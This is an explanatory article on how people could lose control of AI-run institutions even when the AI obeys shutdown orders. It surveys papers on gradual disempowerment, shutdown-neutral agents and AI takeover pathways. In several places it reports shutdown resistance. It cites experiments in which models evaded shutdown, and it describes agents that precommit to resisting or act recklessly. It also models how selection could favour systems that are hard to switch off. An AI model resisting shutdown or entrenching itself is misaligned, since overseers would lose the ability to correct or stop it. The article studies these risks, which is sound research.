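# How people could lose control of institutions run by aligned AI that can be switched off

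## Background: why obedient AI might not keep institutions serving people

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in them. The idea comes from the study of AI risk, which has mostly focused on people who misuse AI and on AI systems that deceive their makers and seize power. Gradual disempowerment can happen without either, if companies, ministries, courts and other institutions pass their work to AI because it is faster or cheaper, and after some years people can no longer change what those institutions do. A narrower and harder question is how people could lose control of an institution, especially permanently, if its AI is aligned and shuts down when they tell it to. Aligned here means roughly that the AI does what the people it acts for want.

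In an invented example, a national agency pays pensions and disability benefits to nine million people. Over fifteen years it has given its AI the job of assessing claims, then checking for fraud and handling appeals, and finally drafting the rules. The minister has a working off-switch, which engineers test every spring. A new government then wins an election on a promise to make disability assessments less harsh. The minister orders the change, and the AI starts on it at once. It also reports, accurately as far as it can tell, that the change affects four thousand other rules in housing, tax and health, and that two million people may get their money months late. Nobody in the ministry can check this forecast except by asking another AI. The last caseworkers who could run the agency by hand retired years ago, so switching the system off would leave pensioners without money by the end of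 the week. The minister settles for a small adjustment that the AI has marked as safe, and so does her successor.

The AI never refused anything. The minister is its principal, a person for whom an AI system acts and who at least holds its off-switch. She also kept her veto, the power to overrule, change or switch off the system, but using it would always have had consequences she was unwilling to accept.

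Parts of the example have counterparts today. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to halt it with a "stop" button or something similar, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the duty of states to regulate AI, quotes this provision but warns that once AI runs power grids, communications or the financial system, shutting it down may be impossible without disrupting a whole civilisation.

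Like the minister, the companies that build the most advanced AI struggle to check its work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that their staff look at only a small part of what AI agents do, usually after several layers of other AI have made a first pass. Anthropic says it has people read about 50 agent records a week, which they pick from an AI monitor's flags after automated filtering and AI summaries. Reviewers who face more output than they can read must either approve it with little scrutiny or pass the reviewing to more AI. The paper predicts that oversight will weaken further once agents set research priorities as well as carrying them out, because staff may then no longer know which goals the agents are pursuing. A benefits agency might adopt AI more slowly than these few software companies, which are unusually eager to use it, but it would also have far fewer people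 who understand the systems.

### Why institutions serve people now

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) gives the main account of how institutions across a whole society could stop serving people even if AI is obedient. A conference version, *Position* (2025), followed at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. The first of the argument's six claims is that people live inside large systems, such as markets and governments, which on the whole give people what they want, but that nothing guarantees this. Kulveit and colleagues call such systems "aligned", a word that most writers on AI use only for individual AI systems.

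The argument depends most on its next claim, about why these systems serve people. Part of the reason is that people control them explicitly by voting, choosing what to buy, boycotting and striking. The rest is implicit control, which comes from being needed. Economies, states and cultures have never been able to run without human labour and thought, so whoever is in charge has had to keep people fed, schooled and more or less willing to cooperate. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has yet existed without it.

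The economy is the simplest case. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product, and pay for labour has made up about 60% for over a century. People can buy coffee because employers need their work and pay them for it. If AI does the work instead, money by default stops flowing mainly to workers, and production follows the wishes of whoever or whatever still has money to spend.

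States also depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. Even a dictator needs security forces made up of people, who can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues, following the sociologist Charles Tilly, trace public schooling and political rights partly to the state's need for people. To show what happens when that need weakens, they use the example of rentier states, which live on oil revenue and similar income more than on their citizens' taxes. These governments can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and their citizens have less influence over them. This evidence is suggestive, but there are exceptions. Norway was already a settled democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one, so a country that automates with strong institutions in place might keep them. But Norway still needs human soldiers, judges and tax officials, whereas a fully automated state would not,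 and no such state has ever existed.

Kulveit and colleagues apply evolutionary theory to culture. Ideas and customs spread from person to person, and a custom that ruins its community tends to disappear with it. This has limited how harmful a culture can become. AI systems that write, recommend and consume culture could remove that limit, since a harmful idea would no longer need living people to carry it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, calls this one of the paper's best points, because until now culture has had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive.

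In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot began to produce a volatile and sometimes hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models could then produce the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it is a small precedent for a cultural pattern spreading partly because machines reproduce it easily.

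The third claim is that once AI can do the work, these systems stop needing people, and people lose both explicit and implicit control over them. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone still has to know what to calculate, and AI can increasingly supply that knowledge too. People can lose control without anyone intending it, because firms that keep people in every decision and states that rely on human administrators fall behind rivals that don't. Students stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, so employers have fewer people to hire and more reason to automate.

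The fourth claim is that AI could make existing faults worse. Social media companies already use trial and error to make their products hard to stop using. Where a system rewards something bad for people, AI can pursue the reward more effectively than people did.

The fifth claim is that the economy, the state and the public can influence one another harmfully as readily as helpfully, so one can't be relied on to correct another. For decades, for example, the tobacco industry used its money to shape both policy and public attitudes. Fixing a problem in one system can also move it to another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, people can eat, but they now depend on the government's payments. Because the government no longer needs their taxes, it also has less reason to care what they think, so their weak position in the economy has become a weak position in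 relation to the state.

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that if such losses build up together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive. Because each AI system may be following its instructions throughout, the researchers think that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

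The argument rests on incentives and historical parallels. Kulveit and colleagues did not test the whole chain, and they list measuring human influence as future work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two gradual scenarios including this one, points out that such accounts assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. If AI stalled while institutions still needed large numbers of people, much of the implicit hold would survive. A more important gap for the question of obedient AI is that Kulveit and colleagues give many reasons why people would lose influence but fewer why they could not take it back, which people with working off-switches would seem well placed to do.

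### What it means to lose control

The researcher Gideon Futerman, writing under the forum handle GideonF (2025), sets out to fill that gap in *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*. The post defines permanent disempowerment as a state in which humanity can no longer meaningfully influence the state and direction of civilisation. That definition alone would also cover a loss that lasted ten years, but the post later applies a stricter standard. A world of automated organisations whose principals keep their vetoes does not count as permanent disempowerment, however long it lasts, as long as people might still coordinate to shut the systems down.

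*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) includes that stricter condition in its definition, under which humanity is permanently disempowered only if it loses meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and also every realistic means of restoring it. People could be numerous and rich and still be disempowered in this sense. They could also keep formal authority after losing effective influence, as the minister did.

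They keep the two halves of the definition apart with two quantities. One, *H*, stands for how much effective influence people have at a given time, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). The other, *Q*, is the probability that people keep or regain their influence, given that some hazardous process *F* has begun. If *E* is the event that they lose it permanently, then

P(*E* | *F*) = 1 − *Q*.

Sienicki and Sienicki offer both quantities as shorthand, and nobody has calibrated either. The shorthand does help readers avoid the common mistake of assuming that a low *H* must be permanent. *H* is low in the benefits agency, but the loss, though bad, would be temporary if the government could train five thousand caseworkers in two years and run the old rules alongside the new. Failure to recover by a particular date doesn't prove that a loss is permanent either. Anyone who claims it is permanent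 has to explain why the means of recovery would remain unavailable.

The same source lays out a case as a pathway, which is a causal story that leads from AI in charge of institutions to permanent disempowerment. A pathway consists of links, for example from the transfer of authority to the erosion of influence, and from there to the loss of any way back. Each link needs its own evidence. Barriers are things that could stop the process, such as an election, a court, or a manual fallback that still works. A gradual pathway can lead to permanent disempowerment without any disaster, so a risk estimate that counts only catastrophes will miss it.

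In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that people may command their machines and still fail to get what they need, just as a farmer who cannot cook stays hungry however good the harvest. They define being in control as being able to set goals that are plausibly within reach and then reach them reliably. The goals must also depend on someone's action, so no one is in control of the sunrise even though it happens on time every day. They name four requirements for control, which the benefits agency meets to very different degrees.

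- The ability to set and reset goals. Voters and the minister still have this. They chose a new policy and said so.
- A working control loop, in which someone senses what is happening, decides, intervenes, and then looks again. The minister's loop is weak at the start, because she learns what the agency does from the AI's own reports.
- Requisite variety, a term from cybernetics for having enough different responses, of enough strength, to deal with whatever gets in the way. She has small adjustments and a total shutdown, and nothing in between.
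- Goals that fit together at different levels. A fraud checker that still works to targets from the old policy will undo part of the new one. Chin and colleagues cite a real case of goals that came apart, in the Netherlands, where AI wrongly flagged benefits applicants for fraud.

On this view, whether control has been lost also depends on whose control is meant and at what level. The minister may lose control of one agency's rules but keep control of the national budget, and the ministry may control a process in which claimants have no say. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it, for instance when fake evidence made with AI overwhelms the courts. A drawback of this broad definition is that it includes losses of control that have existed for a long time, as Chin and colleagues accept. Their four requirements are useful for finding where a particular institution has failed,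 but the definition from Sienicki and Sienicki is better for the end point of a pathway because it excludes losses that people could reverse.

The definition in GideonF's post leaves unclear what people must have influence over, and one reader asked which civilisation it meant. An autonomous person runs their own affairs, not the whole world, and a sovereign state is in a similar position. Humanity might govern itself, with plenty of resources, inside a much larger civilisation of AI systems that it did not steer. By the post's wording, that is permanent disempowerment. Many people would find that outcome acceptable, so anyone building a case should decide beforehand whether it counts.

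### How much people lose, and which people

In some cases, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people keep or even increase their wealth while their share of influence shrinks. For example, crime might fall, public services improve and elections go ahead, but politicians rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with many Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways produce more and richer work than ever but are marginal within modern states.

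Under absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or producers stop making necessities that too few customers can pay for. Kulveit and colleagues quote one forecast of how far this could go, from the AI researcher Andrew Critch. He estimated a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control of the Earth to AI in a way that ends in extinction, with most of the risk falling in the 2030s. This is his personal estimate, and others in the field would give very different ones.

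The milder condition could turn into the harsher one with little warning. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise during the first part of automation and then collapse before it is complete. Voters who watched wages would see good news for years. People can also lose their influence permanently while living comfortably, and they may still be able to regain it even when they are in severe need.

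It also matters whether most people lose control or everyone does. If a few people keep control and the rest lose it, the outcome is power concentration, and some critics hold that this is the whole danger. Kulveit and colleagues think that a great deal of power could instead pass to AI systems at the expense of people in general. If twelve board members commanded the world, humanity would not strictly meet the definitions of having lost all influence, since the twelve are human, but everyone else would hardly notice the difference. That outcome would be terrible, but permanent disempowerment would take a further step, such as the twelve deciding to give up their own vetoes.

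A small experiment shows that an AI can serve its principal faithfully and still reduce other people's influence. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) simulated an AI assistant helping one user in a grid-like space with a bystander present. How often the bystander ended up disempowered depended heavily on the assistant's objective. When the researchers added a power to intervene directly, an assistant that worked out the user's goal and pursued it disempowered the bystander in 96% of the settings they generated, while one that tried to maximise the user's own empowerment did so in 27%. A more capable assistant did not always do more damage. The simulation, with two people on a grid, is far simpler than a country.

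### What would be new

Another reader of GideonF's post objected that people can't lose control they don't already have, and any argument that they will lose control has to answer this. If most citizens of a democracy wanted a particular company to switch off a data centre and stop running an AI model, they could not reliably make that happen, because laws and procedures protect the company. Even a large supermajority could not be sure of succeeding, and certainly could not do it quickly. Companies already break laws, and a few people already hold a great deal of power, mostly for reasons that have little to do with AI, so on this view "gradual disempowerment" just renames a long-standing complaint.

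Someone in the same discussion replied that AI had already played a part in the previous couple of years, and for longer if one counts earlier techniques for turning money into influence, such as algorithmic trading and marketing. This person saw gradual disempowerment as mostly a continuation of existing trends. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, would apparently put more stress on a break from those trends when people become redundant.

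The objection is right about the data centre, and it defeats any argument that shows only that the public could not switch off some AI system next week. The forms of control people have today work more slowly. People can elect a government that changes the law and sends officials to enforce it. Workers can strike, soldiers and civil servants can refuse orders, and as a last resort a population can revolt. All of these are backed by the fact that regimes have run on human labour, so those that failed to meet basic human needs have, until now, eventually collapsed.

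So to add something new, an argument has to identify a slow means of correction that people have now, and show that AI removes it and that nothing of similar strength replaces it. It also has to show that ordinary concentrations of money and power would not have caused the loss anyway. The benefits agency example above meets about half of this standard. It explains why one minister gave in, but not why a determined majority with twenty years and a national budget could not rebuild an agency that people understand.

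### Eight proposed pathways

GideonF's post is the main attempt so far to fill in the missing steps and explain how permanent disempowerment could happen even if engineers could make any single AI system, however powerful, shut down on command. GideonF published it on 29 July 2025 as a summary of an early draft, to get feedback. It was written during a summer research programme in AI safety, with mentoring from Duvenaud, Kulveit, Douglas and David Krueger, who all co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. MATS (2025), the organisation behind the programme, lists an August poster on the same subject by Gideon Futerman, titled "Unplanned Handover". The full paper does not appear to have come out since. The post's eight pathways to disempowerment are therefore hypotheses in outline, and GideonF warns that the short summaries leave out much of the nuance.

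The post sorts the pathways to losing control by what drives them. A shutdown involves a principal who gives the order and an AI system that receives it, so some pathways start with the principals and others with the kind of alignment the AI has. The rest start with the wider system of competition and dependence around both.

Pathways that start with the principals:

- Power concentrates in a few principals, such as the board of a fully automated company or a dictatorship that no longer needs soldiers, workers or public consent.
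- Principals hand over their power to AI, because they think it right or because they fear that someone else will misuse the switch.

Pathways that start with the type of alignment:

- Misaligned, power-seeking AI takes over after all, because the methods that worked on early systems fail on later ones or because selection favours systems that interfere with shutdown.
- Law locks the situation in, for example by giving AI systems a right against arbitrary shutdown.
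- A culture that AI increasingly produces shifts people's values, and perhaps those of AI systems, until disempowerment seems acceptable.

Pathways that start with the wider system:

- Shutdown costs too much, since daily life depends on automated organisations and no backup can replace them.
- The human veto is uncompetitive, so organisations that use it lose to organisations that never do.
- People never coordinate well enough to use their vetoes together, although together they could escape the competition.

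Takeover by misaligned AI is an odd fit among these pathways because the starting assumption that AI is obedient stops being true partway through. In the other seven, that assumption can hold for most or all of the pathway. GideonF claims only weak reason to think the list is close to complete, and part of that reason is the breadth of the last group.

The post describes the pathways one by one but predicts that they will work in combination. In its example, a principal hands power to an AI out of conviction. That conviction came from a culture that AI had shaped and from an AI adviser that had absorbed the same culture. The culture had spread unchecked because governments failed to coordinate against it, largely because people with a stake in the existing systems had lobbied them about the cost of shutdown. Similar interactions complicate remedies. A government that restrains competition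 between companies is itself competing militarily and economically with other governments.

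## What to assume about the AI, and whether the assumption lasts

All eight pathways start with AI that does roughly what people want and shuts down when they tell it to. That description leaves a lot open, and an argument for any of the pathways can fail because of what else its author assumes about the AI. The benefits agency example works only for an AI between two extremes. If the AI had secretly disabled the minister's off-switch, the example would be about rogue AI and would prove nothing about obedient systems. If it had wanted whatever humanity would want after long reflection, it would probably have objected, years earlier, to losing the last caseworkers who could run the agency by hand.

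### What the AI does when someone reaches for the switch

GideonF's post assumes only that a system shuts down when asked and doesn't try to prevent shutdown. The system may still interfere with its off switch by accident, and it has no duty to repair a broken switch or warn people that they are coming to depend on the system. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues set a fuller standard called corrigibility. A corrigible system tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off. It doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, it tends to repair broken safety measures, and it preserves people's ability to correct it as it develops. The benefits agency's AI met the post's standard every spring, when the engineers tested the switch, but it arguably failed to preserve people's ability to correct it, as corrigibility requires.

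The lower standard closely matches a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025). He explains that many goals give an agent a reason to resist shutdown, because it can achieve more by staying on. Developers could try to train AI always to do what people want, or at least to dislike resisting shutdown. But both targets depend on complicated human preferences, which training may miss. For example, an agent that avoids shutdown by deceiving its user is resisting, but one that avoids it by doing good work is not. Thornley therefore proposes a simpler target as a third line of defence, which is to train agents not to care when they shut down.

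Thornley calls each possible life of an agent a trajectory. Thornley wants the agent to have preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths, meaning that it would choose between those at random. Someone might similarly have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none when the mint comes with chocolate chips, even though they would always choose mint with chips over plain mint. Thornley's agent would have no preference between a short trajectory and a long one, however much either was improved.

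An agent that chose at random whether to resist shutdown would be dangerous. Thornley answers that a competent agent in the real world is never certain how long it will run, and every possible running time keeps some probability whatever the agent does. It therefore chooses between gambles over the same set of running times. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent never gives anything up to make one running time more likely than another. One of these conditions is that a competent agent with no preference between the prizes on a wheel won't pay someone to bias the spin.

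In Thornley's example, an agent cares only about making paperclips, and people want to shut it down. The agent can allow this or give up one paperclip to make an early shutdown much less likely.

| | Paperclips if shutdown comes early | Paperclips if shutdown comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) |

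An ordinary agent compares the average number of paperclips from each option. Allowing shutdown gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 and resisting gives 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the agent resists. A neutral agent compares the options within each column. Allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip in each, so the agent allows it, even though its goal is useless to people.

Some choices are better in one column and worse in the other. For these Thornley derives a stronger rule, by which the agent chooses gamble *X* over gamble *Y* whenever

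Σ *u*(*X* | *l*) > Σ *u*(*Y* | *l*),

where *u*(*X* | *l*) measures how well *X* serves the agent's goals if shutdown comes after *l* steps, and the sum covers every possible *l*. The probability of each length doesn't appear. The agent behaves like a person who is certain that nothing they do can affect their chance of dying at any moment. Such a person would still save for next year but wouldn't hire a bodyguard.

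Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested a way of training this, in work that Thornley co-wrote. An agent plays the same small game many times without remembering earlier rounds. It collects coins, and it can press a button that delays its shutdown. Its reward for a coin in round *i* is

λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*,

where *c* is the coin's value, *m* is the most it could have collected in a life of the length it chose, *k* is the number of lengths available, *a* is how often it has already chosen this length, and λ is a constant below 1. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, repeating the first round's choice in the second multiplies the reward by about 0.95, while switching multiplies it by about 1.05. Switching pays, but the agent can't remember what it chose before, so the best it can do is choose at random.

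The researchers scored neutrality by how evenly the agents chose between lengths, with an even choice between two lengths scoring 1. They scored usefulness by how many of the available coins the agents collected given the length they had chosen. A language model trained this way scored 0.96 for neutrality and 1.0 for usefulness on new examples. Smaller agents scored about 0.75 on both measures in grids they had not seen, and were 11% or 18% more useful than agents with ordinary training, depending on the training algorithm. These results are encouraging, but the language model only chose among five written options about a button and two coins.

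Thornley's agents can still get in the way of shutdown by accident. One might build its paperclip factory on top of its only off-switch because that was the most convenient site. Thornley considers this a minor problem, since people can install several switches and the agent is unlikely to block them all by chance. The problem could be bigger in an institution. If a benefits system connects itself to the housing, tax and health systems to be more efficient, it accidentally makes itself harder to switch off. Extra switches wouldn't help, because using any of them would stop pension payments.

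A neutral agent might also commit in advance to resisting shutdown. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent is waiting for news about how much money it can make. Before the news arrives, it can build a robot that will resist shutdown for it if the news is good, but not if the news is bad. The robot raises the agent's expected earnings, given a late shutdown, from $2.50 to about $3.33, so a neutral agent builds it if building is free. Thornley expects such commitments to take enough resources in practice that agents will rarely make them. Anyone describing a case that relies on one would have to explain why it took so few.

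Neutral agents can also be reckless. A neutral agent that cares only about its user's bank balance would steal $2 rather than earn $1 honestly, even if the theft would almost certainly get it shut down and staying on would have earned another $100. It ignores the effect of the theft on how long it will run. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to care about the law, as often as necessary, so only neutrality has to be right the first time. That reply assumes that people can do without the agent while it is shut down. In the benefits agency they couldn't, so dependence on the agent would weaken Thornley's safeguard even if the training worked perfectly.

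### Whether the problem is hard, and what the solution costs

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that anyone has shown the shutdown problem to be as hard as Thornley and others believe. The claim that matters for existential risk is that it is hard to design a competent agent that will shut down on request when its actions would otherwise lead to existential catastrophe. Thorstad examines four arguments for this claim and finds that each is missing a premise or has too little evidence.

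The best-known argument that an AI would resist being switched off is that staying on helps with almost any goal. Thorstad points out that an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and that a catastrophe would frustrate many of them. We would need to know an AI's goals and how much weight each has before predicting that it would resist.

The experimental argument relies on studies such as one by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models got around the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to comply, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply.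 Thorstad is therefore hesitant to treat the study as strong evidence that models resist when both the request and the reasons for it are clear. He adds that nothing serious was at stake in the task.

The other two arguments are theorems. Thornley's shows that an agent that expects to do better by staying on will try to prevent shutdown. Thorstad responds that a request can change what the agent prefers, just as a dog that would rather eat something disgusting it has found in the street drops it when told to. The request is also a sign that something may be going wrong, which gives an agent that cares about the outcome another reason to stop. The other theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, assumes that AI is equally likely to learn any set of goals that fits its training, however strangely those goals apply to new situations. Thorstad finds this implausible, since a model that has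 learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one.

These criticisms show that the arguments are incomplete, but they don't show that future systems will comply. The reply about the dog works only if the AI cares what people want or how things turn out, and opponents of that reply doubt that it does. Thorstad's argument mostly helps anyone who already assumes that AI can be shut down, because it makes that assumption more plausible even for systems without special training.

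Thorstad's second objection is that a neutral agent is less useful because it ignores how its choices affect its chance of being shut down. A tax dodger makes the same mistake if he reasons that he shouldn't pay because he will be better off keeping the money whether or not he goes to jail. He ignores that paying makes jail less likely. If a short life yielded 1 coin and a long one 100, an agent that chose evenly between them would average about 50, while an ordinary agent would take the 100. The gap can be arbitrarily large. Cullen and colleagues accept that total coins would be a more natural measure of usefulness, but they reject it because an agent that maximised it would prefer longer lives and might therefore resist shutdown.

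So part of the drawback can't be separated from the safety. A government might hardly notice that part, because officials who want a system to keep running can leave it on. Recklessness could do the government more harm. In either case, Thorstad's complaint gives developers a reason not to use a solution they have.

### A solution that exists, or one that every system uses

GideonF's post assumes that researchers have solved the shutdown problem, but not that every deployed system uses the solution. If there were ten million AI agents and 99.9% of them could be shut down, ten thousand could not. A developer might skip the training that makes shutdown possible, to save money or keep up with a rival, and anyone who can download a model might retrain it so that it can no longer be shut down.

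A few companies could currently make a solution to alignment nearly universal among businesses. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for 88% of companies' paid use of language models through APIs. But this concentration also means a flaw in one supplier's method would affect many institutions at once, whereas institutions staffed by different people are less likely to fail together.

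If a case assumes that some systems lack the solution, a sceptic can reply that governments should require it, and anyone making the case must then explain why they wouldn't or couldn't. Assuming that every system has the solution makes the case harder to build but rules out that reply.

### Whom the AI is aligned to

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) proposes asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up for it, rather than whether it is aligned. A system can perform almost perfectly, and do so openly, while sacrificing one group's interests to another's. In predictive policing, for example, the communities that the software affects most have the least opportunity to correct it. The nine million people who depend on the benefits agency are in much the same position, since none of them can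 switch off its AI.

Just before an election, the minister's AI would behave differently depending on whom it served. If it were aligned to her personally, it might time good news to help her win. An AI aligned to her office would refuse to campaign and would obey her opponent as soon as he took office. One aligned to the ministry might defend the ministry's budget against both of them, and one aligned to the company that built it might make itself hard to replace. An AI aligned to humanity would have to decide whose wishes counted, because nobody can give orders on humanity's behalf.

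In a reply to a critic of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit poses a dilemma about whom the United States government's AI systems would be aligned to. If they were aligned to the government and the state in general, officials would have no real power and would rubber-stamp what the AI did. If they were aligned to particular people, such as the president, the republic would become a personal dictatorship, which Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens would fight.

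The critic asks why officials wouldn't see the first outcome coming and change the AI's goals. The critic also asks why an AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal purposes, such as protecting its people. Perhaps it would, but protecting people doesn't give them influence. The question about foresight is harder to answer. Kulveit doubts that officials would do this, because the person nominally in charge of a large organisation often serves it more than they direct it.

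The dilemma also leaves out the middle option of aligning each system to a limited office. The president's AI would obey lawful presidential orders, and the courts and the legislature would each have their own AI. This avoids making one person a dictator and resembles the way constitutions already divide power among people. It works only if office-holders can still judge what their AI tells them and formal office still carries power.

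Elections would have to keep working too. Chin and colleagues describe voting as a way for people to align a government, because they can remove leaders who act against their wishes. Leaders can also try to bring people into line with the government, for instance by restricting free speech, and an AI aligned to the government in power would make that easier. So knowing that an AI is aligned isn't enough to know whether voters are still in control.

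The principal is also harder to define when the AI is aligned to an institution. A state can't operate an off switch itself, so some official has to control it, and that official may want something different from the state. The description of each case should therefore specify both whose aims the AI pursues and whose order will stop it.

### How strong the alignment is

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes four kinds of control that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguished in 2020. Under explicit control, an AI follows orders literally. Under implicit control, it interprets them with common sense. Under intention-based control, it works out what people probably want. Under delegated control, it does what it believes they would approve of, without waiting to be told.

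Better alignment can reduce both the harm that AI does to people and the influence people have. When the minister orders gentler assessments, a literal-minded AI might change the rule and leave two million people without money. An AI with common sense would warn her first. One that models her intentions might guess that she wants to avoid a scandal and offer a small adjustment. Under delegated control, it might already have made that adjustment before the election. Each step prevents some mistakes but leaves less for the minister to decide.

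Under Kulveit's standard, which is near the middle of the range, an aligned AI does what its developer wants and approves, and resolves conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad. Kulveit thinks that gradual disempowerment can happen with such AI, even without power concentration. It would not happen if "aligned" meant that the AI carried out what humanity would want on reflection (coherent extrapolated volition). The critic disagrees about the middle standard and, if systems meet it, worries much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI. Another participant objected that AI that met the standard wouldn't seek power either, so both dangers would shrink.

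An argument that people could lose control gains little by assuming an AI that meets the highest standard, because an opponent can reply that such an AI would refuse to let this happen. That reply may not hold, since a benevolent goal can still conflict with a human veto, as *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues. But an author whose argument needs the AI to be foolish or indifferent about obvious harms should say that it assumes an AI below Kulveit's standard.

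The table sets out which of the eight pathways survive each assumption, if the others stay weak.

| Assumption | Pathways that survive |
|---|---|
| **Shutdown, weak:** the AI obeys, but may block its switch by accident | All eight |
| **Shutdown, strong:** it also keeps the switch working and affordable to use | Most. Dependence largely drops out, and so does takeover unless later systems lack this property |
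| **Coverage, weak:** a solution exists | All eight |
| **Coverage, strong:** every system uses it, permanently and at any level of ability | Seven. Takeover drops out, and handover and legal lock-in work only if people stop using switches that still function |
| **Principal, an institution** | All eight. Officials may keep the switch and lose everything else |
| **Principal, a few people** | Power concentration follows most directly. The others need those few to give up their vetoes, or to be unable to use them |
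| **Principal, humanity** | Power concentration needs someone to capture the AI first. The rest survive if nobody can give orders for humanity |
| **Strength, weak:** the AI does what its developer approves | All eight |
| **Strength, strong:** every AI wants what humanity would want on reflection | Perhaps handover and dependence, as outcomes that people might endorse |

### When the assumption expires

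In the takeover pathway, competition may keep pushing developers to build more powerful systems until the method that aligned the early ones fails. The method may also work only most of the time. If it had an independent 98% chance of aligning each new generation, the chance of fifty successes in a row would be about 36% (0.98^50). To keep that chance above 90%, the success rate would have to be about 99.8% for each generation.

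A single failure would not be enough for a takeover. The developer might catch it in testing, and people would still have millions of obedient systems to help them contain it. A takeover would require either a failure that tests miss in a system strong enough to overcome the rest, or a flaw that affects most systems at once.

There is weak evidence that AI can develop the necessary tendencies. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of properties that could contribute to a loss of control, and rated self-preservation "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability. The studies used narrow, artificial settings and tested systems released up to mid-2025, so they provide little evidence about the systems this pathway depends on.

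GideonF's post also proposes a slower route, through selection. Systems that can be shut down have other goals, and pursuing those goals sometimes accidentally interferes with shutdown. If the systems that interfere most also survive most often, each generation will contain more of them, although nobody designed them to resist. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a similar pressure, in which systems that don't prioritize gaining power lose influence to those that do.

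In an invented example, a thousand AI systems run the offices of a large country, and ten of them happen to be hard to switch off because they have spread their work across many other services. Each year the operators retire 20% of the ordinary systems but only 10% of the hard-to-stop ones. After the first year, 792 ordinary systems and 9 hard-to-stop ones remain, and the operators copy them in equal proportion until they have a thousand again. The hard-to-stop share has then risen from 1% to about 1.12%.

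The ratio of awkward to ordinary systems grows by a factor of 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 a year. The awkward share is about 3% after ten years, 10% after twenty, 53% after forty and 92% after sixty. If the operators replaced their systems every month, with the same retirement rates each time, the share would reach 92% after sixty months, or five years.

A modest inspection would reverse this. If inspectors remove a fraction *d* of the awkward systems in each round before copying, the ratio is multiplied by 1.125 × (1 − *d*). It shrinks whenever *d* is more than one ninth, so catching one awkward system in five would be enough. Thornley's argument suggests that catching them should be fairly easy, because a neutral agent won't give anything up to hide what it is doing. For the awkward share to keep growing, the operators would have to stop inspecting, or keep the awkward systems because they were profitable.

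Selection also needs a trait that passes from one generation to the next. An AI's habit of tying its work into other systems could qualify, because it could survive copying and retraining, whereas a factory that happens to stand on an off-switch passes nothing on. Thornley notes that exact copies of a neutral agent are neutral too, so the variation would have to come from new training, new designs or changes in how the systems work together. Even then, a system that is hard to switch off may still not seek power. GideonF's post suggests that selection could eventually produce AI that takes over, but a full case must include an explanation of how an accidental habit becomes a determined effort to gain power.

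An AI might also accept shutdown when stopping would do little harm, but refuse when it would ruin the company the AI works for. Tests would miss this unless they included such a crisis. This scenario needs fewer generations than selection does, but it weakens the starting assumption that the AI can be switched off, because an AI that obeys only when little is at stake never fully met that assumption.

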